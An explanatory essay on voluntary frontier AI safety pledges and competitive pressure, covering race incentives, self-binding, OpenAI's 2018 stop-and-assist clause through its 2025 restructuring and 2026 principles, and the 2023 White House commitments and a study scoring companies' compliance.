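# Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments and what happens to them under competition

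## Why a company binds itself, and what counts as breaking a pledge

Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments are public safety promises that AI companies have made without any law requiring them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and the companies that train such models are called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2018, companies in this group have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to hold models back until they could make them safe and, in one case, to stop competing and help a rival. They made some of these promises individually and others jointly, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

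A company that makes a voluntary safety pledge mostly decides for itself whether to keep it. Competitive pressure is the added difficulty of keeping a pledge when rivals that promised less, or that have stopped keeping their promises, gain ground.

### Why being first pays

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes what a company gains by reaching a new capability first. It can keep its methods secret and go on selling the better product. Customers who have built on its system find it costly to switch. It also gets early access to scarce resources such as chips, data and skilled researchers. Safety work takes money and time, and sometimes a company gives up a lucrative product because it cannot make it safe. A company loses more from each month of testing when being first is worth more.

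How much a company gains by leading is uncertain. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, conceded that late entrants often do better than pioneers, since they can copy the leader's research and wait for the market and the law to settle. They said they were analyzing the pessimistic case, in which leading brings at least a moderate advantage. Companies may also compete just to stay ahead, with no fixed end point, and the pressure is then greatest when the leaders are close together.

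Suppose one company in a close race cuts its safety work to move faster. Its expected position improves at the others' expense, so each of them has a reason to cut too. Once they all have, their positions are roughly the same as before, but their products are riskier. They would all have preferred that everyone stay careful, but no company gains by being careful alone. Drug companies also race, but they do not cut safety work in this way. Askell and colleagues' best explanation was that regulators, courts and buyers penalize drug companies for unsafe products, while AI companies faced little of that pressure in 2019.

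In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simplified version of such a race. In each round, paired players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind.

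The finding about the opponent held in every version of the analysis. The finding about falling behind is weaker, since it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. Both came from exploratory work after the planned tests had failed, and the players were individuals in a game, with no investors or staff to answer to. The results are suggestive evidence about companies at best, though they fit the theory on one point that matters for pledges, which is that people grow less careful when they see a rival being careless.

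### Tied to the mast

A company that sees this pressure coming has a reason to limit its later choices in advance. This is called self-binding, and the standard example is Ulysses in the *Odyssey*. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to their deaths, but he knew he would lose his judgment once he heard it. So he plugged his crew's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast and hold their course whatever he did.

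A person can gain by giving up a choice if other people enforce the restriction. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) established this idea in economics with the example of a man buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to him, he would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows he would go higher. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

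Companies can seldom make such a bet, but they can stake their reputation. Schelling argued that this works only if the audience knows both what was promised and what happened. His example of a failure is from 1950, when the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced more aid for countries with sound policies and less for the rest. The agency had never fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the announcement was not very convincing.

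In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster was more suspicious of self-binding than he had been in his earlier work. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected to that work, saying that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thought this too stark, but nearer the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. He pointed out that Ulysses constrained his rowers too, by putting wax in their ears.

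Frontier developers' most elaborate attempt to bind themselves is the safety framework, a company's published rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower a model's risk, such as blocking harmful requests or protecting the model from theft. Under a typical rule, if a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before release. The level of capability that triggers such a requirement is called a capability threshold. Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR does not count every safety document as a framework. It lists IBM among the companies without one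 in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and set no rules for severe risks.

No law required Anthropic to publish its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic (2026) later explained why it did. The company hoped the policy would make safeguards a requirement for launching a model, so that its large and growing staff would treat them as urgent. It also wanted rivals to copy the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

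A company may bind itself to prevent a law or to encourage one. Askell and colleagues noted that industries sometimes regulate themselves to keep the government from doing it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who had worked with METR on the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, described his hope that lawmakers would build on voluntary practice. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since a company with either one could publish much the same text.

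A company may also make a pledge because its people believe the danger is real. Askell and colleagues observed that many people in companies care how their products affect the world. Frontier developers want to hire such people, so a pledge can help with recruitment. In the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that many people had relied on Anthropic's promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this but that he had seen few specifics. A pledge can also help win the trust of customers, who cannot inspect a large AI model themselves and must rely mostly on what its maker tells them.

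### When keeping a pledge pays

A company's reason for making a promise may not be a reason to keep it. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, found that when no outsider enforces an agreement, a party stops complying if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, similarly found that a firm keeps its word to customers when cheating would lose it more in future profits than it would gain.

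The same reasoning gives a rough test for a safety pledge. Let *c* be the cost of keeping it, *p* the chance that somebody notices a breach, *R* the loss of trust and staff that would follow, and *F* any legal penalty. A company moved only by its own interest keeps the pledge as long as

*c* ≤ *p*(*R* + *F*).

In an invented example, keeping a pledge costs a company $200 million. Breaking it would cost $500 million in lost trust, departing staff and fines if the breach were discovered, and the chance of discovery is one half. The expected cost of a breach is therefore $250 million, more than the cost of keeping the pledge, so the company keeps it. Then a rival releases a better model. Customers begin to leave, every month of extra testing loses more of them, and the cost of keeping the pledge, *c*, rises to $600 million. The company now breaks the pledge. Better inspection would not prevent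 this, because even certain discovery would cost only $500 million.

A pledge can also fail without a rival. At a cost of 200, breaking it becomes worthwhile once the chance of discovery drops below 0.4, and vague wording alone may lower the chance that far.

The formula assumes that companies are purely self-interested. Askell and colleagues made the same assumption for much of their paper, though they called it a worst case and found it implausible. The formula therefore omits a further reason for a company to keep its word, which is sincere fear of what its models could do. Askell and colleagues expected such motives to push against caution only rarely. But a sincere company may also conclude that holding back alone would hand the lead to careless rivals, and this reasoning was part of the case for Anthropic's 2026 withdrawal of its promise to pause.

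The larger omission is that a company can openly rewrite a pledge and give its reasons, instead of keeping or breaching it. People are certain to notice, but they will mind less than if they had caught the company cheating. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the company would lose 100 in trust by rewriting openly. With the rival ahead, it would lose 600 by keeping the pledge, an expected 250 by breaching it and 100 by rewriting it, so it rewrites. But rewriting would also have been its best choice before the rival moved, when it would have lost only 200 by keeping the pledge. If a company loses little by changing a pledge, self-interest will hold it to the pledge only while it would lose even less by keeping it.

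### Five forms of defection

Defection here means ceasing in any way to do what a company pledged, whatever the motive. Askell and colleagues noted that a company may defect without intending to, by failing to foresee the effects of low spending on safety, and that when an agreement is vague, there is no clear line between defecting and complying. Defection takes five forms, which one invented pledge can illustrate. A company promises that from 1 July, before it releases any new model, an outside laboratory will test whether the model can help with biological weapons, and that the company will publish the results.

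- Open breach: in September the company releases a new model without the test and admits it.
- Missed deadline: the laboratory begins its first test the following March.
- Token fulfilment: the laboratory gets one afternoon with the model, and the company publishes half a page.
- Narrow reading: the company calls its September release an update, so that it is not a "new model" and needs no test.
- Rewriting: in August the company changes "every new model" to "new models where practicable".

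Only an open breach is immediately obvious to everyone. A company that interprets its promise narrowly, or fulfils it only in token form, can still claim to have kept it. That makes others less likely to call it a breach and reduces the company's loss if they do. Schelling made the same point about bargaining. He wrote that a negotiator who has to retreat needs an "excuse", and that the best kind is a reinterpretation of the original commitment that even the other side will accept.

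### Breaking a pledge and revising it

Rewriting belongs on the list because it can undo a promise as completely as breaking it. But a responsible company also rewrites a rule when it learns that the rule was bad. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that frameworks regularly include an intention to update the policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. The number of revisions is therefore weak evidence that a company has broken its pledge.

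Karnofsky argued that companies should be able to revise their commitments because AI changes fast. A company that ties itself to a rule written in ignorance may end up doing things that do little for safety, while its staff learn to satisfy the letter of the rule and forget its purpose. He thought it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", and that the mere fact of a change should count neither for nor against it. A reader replied on LessWrong that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky's post had already addressed this objection, saying it was wrong to claim that Anthropic could revise its policy at any time, because the revision had been a long and laborious process, begun a year earlier. Such internal friction does make a policy harder to rewrite, but the company itself decides how much friction there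 is.

When a company announces that it is dropping part of a pledge, good reasons and excuses look much alike. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, a later chapter by Telser, opens with Machiavelli's advice that a ruler need not keep faith against his interest "when the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist". Machiavelli added that princes had never lacked a plausible pretext. An observer can ask whether the company's reason would still hold if no rival had gained ground. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that risk was low. A company that replaced such a test with a slower, more informative one would be serving the purpose of its pledge, whatever its rivals were doing. If it instead dropped the test because a competitor had just released a model without one, it might still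 have an argument, but it would be acting under the temptation that self-binding is meant to guard against.

It makes sense to start with what a company promised and whether the wording was exact enough for an outsider to tell if the company had kept its pledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks of twelve companies, found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether the companies had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice from each of its peers would have scored only 54 percent, three times the median score.

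*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined voluntary commitments under which the companies define the risks, choose the criteria and interpret the results themselves. By July 2026 several companies had published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that these had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides.

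The next question is what ends the pledge, which may be a date, a clause triggered by a rival's conduct, or a decision by the company alone. The last is how much the company gives up by keeping the pledge when a rival is ahead. A company can settle in advance how the pledge is worded, how it is checked and how it ends, but this loss depends on competitors and can rise sharply within a week even if the company does nothing.

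## OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing and help a rival

In April 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with a responsible rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory, a little over two years old, with nothing to sell. The promise, known as the stop-and-assist clause or, to some insiders, merge-and-assist, appears in its Charter, a one-page statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

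Unlike most safety pledges, this one applies only once a rival pulls ahead, which is when OpenAI would have to give up the most to keep it.

### How the clause works

OpenAI said it made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Suppose two laboratories are a few months apart. The leader wants to test its model for half a year, but it expects the other to overtake it in that time, so it tests for one month. If the follower drops out and lends its staff, the leader can take the full half year. The Charter does not require the leader to promise anything in return, so OpenAI would have to rely on its judgment that the rival was already cautious.

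The promise applies if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is an example, so OpenAI can choose a different threshold. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

The clause follows from how OpenAI described its mission. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it would try to build AGI itself but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. Co-founder Greg Brockman said in a 2019 interview that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and nonprofits, quoted the remark in an April 2025 open letter.

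Under the Charter's next heading, however, OpenAI wrote that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The two principles are compatible while OpenAI leads, but once a responsible rival leads, OpenAI has reasons both to stop competing and to catch up. The specific promise ought to prevail over the general aim, but the Charter does not say so.

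### What OpenAI left undefined

The Charter does not specify who judges whether a rival is value-aligned, so OpenAI decides by default, even though it has the most to lose if the answer is yes. OpenAI also never described what a value-aligned project looks like, so a reader could require the rival to be a charity or accept any company with a serious safety team.

"Close to building AGI" is a little clearer, because the Charter defines AGI. But the Charter has no test for whether a system meets that definition or how close one is to meeting it. Tech Trenches, a technology blog, recounts press reports that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to a different standard, systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. A rival could be close to meeting one standard but far from meeting the other.

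The promise is also vague about what OpenAI would do. To "stop competing" might mean ending the training of frontier models while continuing to sell ChatGPT, or closing the business. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to lending computing power, handing over model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or merging. OpenAI could leave this vague with little consequence in 2018 because it had no customers or outside shareholders, but it now has both.

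OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could help a rival only if the rival agreed, and a leading company might prefer not to open its laboratory to a competitor's staff. Antitrust law could also get in the way, since authorities scrutinize any deal in which one large company agrees to stop competing with another. Much milder cooperation has already raised this worry. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that the companies' antitrust concerns had made many people suspect ulterior motives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation.

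OpenAI also wrote the clause for a situation in which only one rival is ahead. If two responsible rivals are ahead and OpenAI helps one, the other comes under more pressure, and the race continues without OpenAI as a competitor.

### The argument that OpenAI already had to step aside

An essay of March 2026 made the case that the clause had come into force. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, a summary of the essay on a news site for programmers, mentions two facts on which it relied. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shortened his forecasts until they put AGI roughly two years away. And OpenAI's flagship GPT models ranked below models from Anthropic and Google on AI leaderboards. With every step that the conclusion needs, the argument runs as follows:

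1. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and to assist, a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first.
2. AGI is about two years away.
3. Anthropic's and Google's models rank above OpenAI's.
4. A company whose models rank higher is closer to AGI.
5. At least one of these two companies has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.
6. That company is value-aligned and safety-conscious.
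7. Therefore OpenAI must stop competing with it and start assisting it.

OpenAI's Charter does contain this promise, but it names no outside judge, so what OpenAI's own leaders believe about the timing of AGI matters more than what anyone else believes. Altman said around the start of 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term about to begin, which ends in January 2029. That forecast is good evidence against OpenAI in particular, because a company that tells the public AGI is near cannot easily claim that it is too far off for the clause to apply. Still, chief executives have reasons to sound optimistic in front of investors and recruits, and Altman was not forecasting which company would build AGI first.

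The weakest step is inferring from leaderboards that a developer is close to AGI. LM Arena, a prominent leaderboard, shows people two anonymous answers to the same question and lets them vote for the better one. Its scores measure which chatbot's answers people prefer, whereas the Charter defines AGI as systems that autonomously do most paid work better than humans. Some leaderboards use harder tests and may be better evidence of general ability. But any ranking gives only the order of the competitors, so the leader may still be far from AGI.

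OpenAI's leaders seem to have treated topping the leaderboard and approaching AGI as separate contests. Tangermann wrote in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman was reportedly setting the pursuit of AGI aside to fend off steep competition, and quoted the line "We should be at the top of things like LM arena." That weakens the essay's inference, because Altman would hardly have had to choose between the two if they were the same thing. It also suggests that OpenAI competes harder when it falls behind.

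Altman's timeline also falls short of the Charter's example, which concerns one project's chance of success. A forecast that somebody will build AGI is a weaker claim. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that at least one company builds AGI within two years, and the companies' successes are largely independent. The front-runner might then have only a 30 percent chance, and no company would have a better-than-even chance. If the leading companies are instead so close that whatever works for one soon works for the others, several might each have a 55 percent chance. OpenAI would probably be among them, so it would be hard to say that any rival was going to get there "before we do". The clause fits best when one rival is well ahead, and a narrow lead on a leaderboard is not enough to establish that.

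The essay's argument also depends on a rival having the right values. Google is a difficult candidate, since Altman wrote in 2015, while proposing what became OpenAI, that it seemed good for "someone other than Google" to build advanced AI first. Anthropic is a better one, because former OpenAI staff founded it and Amodei, who leads it, fought for the clause while he was at OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that in 2026 Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause. In 2025, Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to find out whether OpenAI considered other frontier companies not to be "mission aligned", and on what grounds.

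So the essay did not establish that OpenAI was in breach, and no outsider could have, because every disputed point depends on a judgment that OpenAI reserved for itself. Schelling's Marshall Plan agency left its audience in the same position.

By September 2026, OpenAI had launched a model called Astra and spoken of AGI in connection with it. Tech Trenches pointed out that the launch materials did not show how Astra met the Charter's definition of AGI, which was still in place. If OpenAI did turn out to be reaching AGI before any rival, the clause would not apply, which is a further difficulty for the argument.

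### The clause meets its first investor

The clause came under commercial pressure within about a year. In 2019 OpenAI decided it could not raise enough money from donations, so it created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit. It announced that all investors and employees would sign agreements putting the subsidiary's obligation to the Charter first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. In a follow-up letter of May 2025, Not For Private Gain quoted the subsidiary's operating agreement, under which its duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". On paper this was a strong commitment, since the people who could lose money because of the clause were to accept that risk in advance.

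Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019. In an April 2026 investigation for *The New Yorker*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described what happened to the clause during the negotiations. They drew on memos by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and on more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while working there. According to Tech Brew, a business newsletter, the notes show that Amodei had argued for including a merge-and-assist clause in the Charter.

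According to the magazine's account of the Microsoft deal, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. Preserving the clause was at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision letting Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him.

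Amodei went on to found a direct competitor, so he is not a neutral witness, although notes taken at the time are better evidence than memory alone. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", and these claims remain allegations. If the story is true, OpenAI could still have stopped competing and helped a rival without merging. But the veto gave an investor control over a merger, the fullest kind of help, which Amodei evidently thought was most of the promise's value.

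Altman continued to cite the clause in public. Not For Private Gain's April letter refers to a March 2023 podcast interview in which he described the freedom to stop competing and assist another organization as one benefit of nonprofit control.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have given up control and done charitable work in health care, education and science. The plan did not mention the Charter. Not For Private Gain warned that the new company could "easily abandon" the clause later, even if it said it would honor it.

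OpenAI changed course on 5 May 2025 and said the nonprofit would keep control, but it still planned to abolish the cap on investors' profits. It explained that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world of "many great AGI companies". The stop-and-assist clause rests on much the same assumption of a single dominant effort, though OpenAI did not make that connection.

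Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they argued that rivals "with no charitable commitment" to beneficial AGI were growing, and that AGI might end up in the hands of a few powerful people and companies. They named xAI, Meta and Google, and cited the sums they were raising or spending. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest in OpenAI's recent funding rounds because of its unusual structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changes. They argued that if OpenAI could not compete with better-funded companies, it would be less able to ensure beneficial AGI.

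This is a serious argument, and it is consistent with the clause, which never required OpenAI to stop competing with a careless rival. But it makes the clause much harder to trigger. If a rival needs a charitable commitment to count as value-aligned, hardly any frontier developer could qualify, and OpenAI would have good grounds to keep competing with the rest.

The attorneys general of both states let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 after obtaining concessions. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) described these as ensuring that OpenAI would prioritize safety and use charitable assets for their intended purpose. The two states' agreements handled the Charter differently.

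An official from Bonta's office and a lawyer for OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under its fourth paragraph, the new company "will publish" the Charter "as published at" its web address, to describe the principles the company will use to pursue the mission. The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

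So OpenAI has a legal duty to publish the clause, but it is less clear whether it must leave the wording unchanged. The phrase "as published at" could mean the text as it stood in October 2025 or whatever OpenAI posts at that address. The memorandum lists changes that need the nonprofit's approval, such as amending the company's mission, and others that require the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' notice. Neither list includes amending the Charter.

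Delaware's condition is stronger. The new company's mission must include "using the principles" in the Charter, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A lawyer in the Delaware office told the *Financial Times* that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got".

In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, which had fought the restructuring, welcomed OpenAI's recommitment to the clause. It added that the promise would legally bind the new company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it was not, and called on OpenAI to disclose how it would put the clause into practice.

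The clause might have more force because the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. OpenAI placed the clause under the Charter's heading "Long-term safety", so an attorney general could argue that a decision to stop competing is a safety decision. The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt a model's release, which would partly stop OpenAI from competing. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's conditions include a power to order the company to help a rival.

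The people who would decide whether OpenAI stops competing have reasons to avoid doing so. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, found that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit would also lose heavily if the company stopped competing. At the restructuring it held 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

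The report card also used evidence from *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company's leaders. According to court filings, Altman held more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. This evidence concerns conflicts of interest, not the clause itself, but some of those companies could lose a large customer if OpenAI stepped back from the frontier.

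By the rough test for a self-interested company, keeping this pledge could cost nearly as much as the whole business is worth. The chance that anyone could prove a breach is small, and no plausible loss of trust or legal penalty comes near that cost. A company would keep such a promise only if its directors believed in it.

### The Charter and the principles of 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, lists five principles that guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist clause is not among them. Euronews (2026) compared the list with the 2018 text and reported that there was now "no mention of stepping aside to help a greater cause".

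The passage closest to the Charter's clause is under resilience, where Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that serious safety problems were solved "before proceeding further with our work". It is broader than the clause in that it does not depend on a rival being ahead. But it is a forecast rather than a commitment, and OpenAI would resume its own work afterwards. The safety work with Anthropic and Google that Yildirim described in September is more like this passage than the clause, because all three companies kept competing.

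OpenAI's Charter page still carried the clause, word for word, in a copy saved on 16 August 2026, and its introduction described the Charter as the principles "we use" to carry out the mission. Euronews was right about the new document, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had withdrawn the old one. Altman did not mention the Charter. The programmer Simon Willison checked its history the day after the principles appeared and found that it had not changed since at least March 2019.

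Some evidence suggests that the principles have replaced the Charter in practice. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its work "is guided by five core principles" and listed Altman's. The company has not explained how the principles relate to the Charter, although Altman promised in the post announcing them to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". If he meant them to replace the Charter, he broke that promise in the same post, and OpenAI would also have to answer to Delaware, which made use of the Charter's principles a condition of the restructuring.

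Neither document appears to have replaced the other. As of December 2026, the clause is still in OpenAI's published Charter, with no known withdrawal since the August copy. OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to keep publishing the Charter. The company has never said which rivals, if any, it considers value-aligned, or what help it would give them.

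## The White House commitments of 2023

The commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House on 21 July 2023 cover ordinary work, such as testing a new model and reporting its faults, so competition could affect them from the next release onwards. OpenAI's promise to help a rival, by contrast, applies only in a situation that may never arise.

In May 2023, President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies then asked for another meeting about cybersecurity. Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection joined the original four for the July announcement. Eight more companies followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple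 became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, as GZERO Media's *Apple signs Joe Biden’s pledge* reported. xAI never publicly signed, and FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* could not establish whether the White House had asked it to.

The White House presented the pledge as a stopgap, describing it in September as an "important bridge to government action". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called it "a valuable first step" in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but wanted binding rules to follow.

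A joint pledge holds up better under competition than one company's promise, but only if each company believes the others are keeping their word. It therefore matters a good deal how much of the pledge outsiders can check.

### What the companies promised

The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. Outsiders can check three of them fairly well:

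- Reward people who find flaws. Companies promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses such as unsafe behavior, or to add AI systems to the bug bounty programs they already ran. A company has to publish the rules of such a scheme if it wants anyone to take part.
- Mark AI-generated audio and images, for instance with a watermark, and provide tools to detect whether the company's own system made them. Anybody can try the tools. Text is outside this commitment.
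- Publish a report with each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits, its suitable and unsuitable uses, and the safety tests behind the release.

Another two are partly visible:

- Test models by red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find out what harm it could do. The companies promised to use both their own staff and independent experts, and to look at biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, self-replication and bias. An outsider can see that a company reports such tests but not how hard the testers tried.
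- Share information about risks with other companies and with governments. Membership of a forum is public, but what the members tell each other is not.

An outsider can do little with the remaining three:

- Protect unreleased model weights from theft. Companies promised to store the weights securely, to limit access to people who need it for their jobs, and to run a program for detecting insiders who might steal them. This is one of the more specific commitments, but a company has good reason to keep the details secret.
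- Prioritize research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
- Use advanced AI to help with "society's greatest challenges", such as climate change and cancer.

The last two commitments are so broad that almost any large technology company could claim to meet them. Secrecy is not the obstacle, since the research is often public.

The White House did not specify how long a company should test, how many outside experts it should use, what access they should have or what should happen if a model does badly. Companies promised to report the tests they used to judge a model's fitness for release, but none of the eight commitments required them to hold back a model that failed. The introduction to the July text does, however, describe a "duty" to make sure products are safe before the public gets them.

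### Which models, and until when

In July the White House limited the pledge's model-specific promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a new one would have to surpass. Ee and O'Brien describe this explicit focus on frontier models as one of the announcement's notable features in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI.

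The word "current" could refer to July 2023 or to the day of each release. On the first reading, the pledge covers practically every flagship model released since then. On the second, the baseline rises with the best model on the market, so a company in second place could launch its strongest model ever, fall slightly short of the leader's, and not have to red-team it or report on it. That would exempt the companies furthest behind, which also have the strongest reason to hurry.

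The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has a better test for which models are covered. It applies to models more powerful than the most advanced one the same company has already produced, so a company's new flagship counts even if a rival's is better. Cheaper or smaller models still fall outside it. The red-teaming and reporting commitments concern public releases, so they don't cover models a company uses only internally. The September text also has more qualifications than the July one. Companies need to give attention to each listed danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and both testing and information sharing must be consistent with privacy law and existing contracts. Neither version makes clear whether the September wording replaced the July wording for the first seven companies.

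In both versions, companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The commitments have no end date and no exception for a company whose rivals have fallen short, so on paper they are stricter than some of the frameworks that companies wrote for themselves. But the White House did not define how similar the regulations would have to be or which government would have to make them. The European Union has since enacted mandatory requirements in its AI Act, and a company could argue that these replaced the pledge, at least in Europe. Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 also imposed some obligations, but President Donald Trump rescinded it after taking office in January 2025.

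### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive attempt to check whether the companies had kept the pledge, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on words in the White House text. For each indicator, they searched a company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 for evidence that it had done what it promised. A company scored 1 if they found enough evidence and 0 otherwise. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled the evidence used to judge it.

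Two of the four researchers independently made each of the 480 decisions, one for each of 30 indicators at each of 16 companies, and agreed on 363, about 76 percent. All four discussed the rest. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments, which suggests that two honest companies could also have read the same promise differently.

The average score was 52 percent in the published abstract and 53 or 54 percent in other copies of the paper, a difference too small to affect any conclusion. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple scored lowest, meeting four indicators (about 13 percent), though it had joined only five months before the cutoff.

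| Commitment | Average score (%) | OpenAI (%) | Apple (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92 | 100 | 0 |
| Publish reports on models | 64 | 71 | 14 |
| Research societal risks | 55 | 75 | 50 |
| Share information on risks | 53 | 100 | 25 |
| Test models by red-teaming | 35 | 100 | 0 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35 | 67 | 0 |
| Reward people who find flaws | 34 | 100 | 0 |
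| Protect model weights | 17 or 23 | 67 | 0 |

The last row has two averages because the paper scores Palantir, a data analytics company, inconsistently. The headline average is 17 percent, with Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero. The paper's detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 percent and leaves ten companies on zero. Protecting model weights has the lowest average either way.

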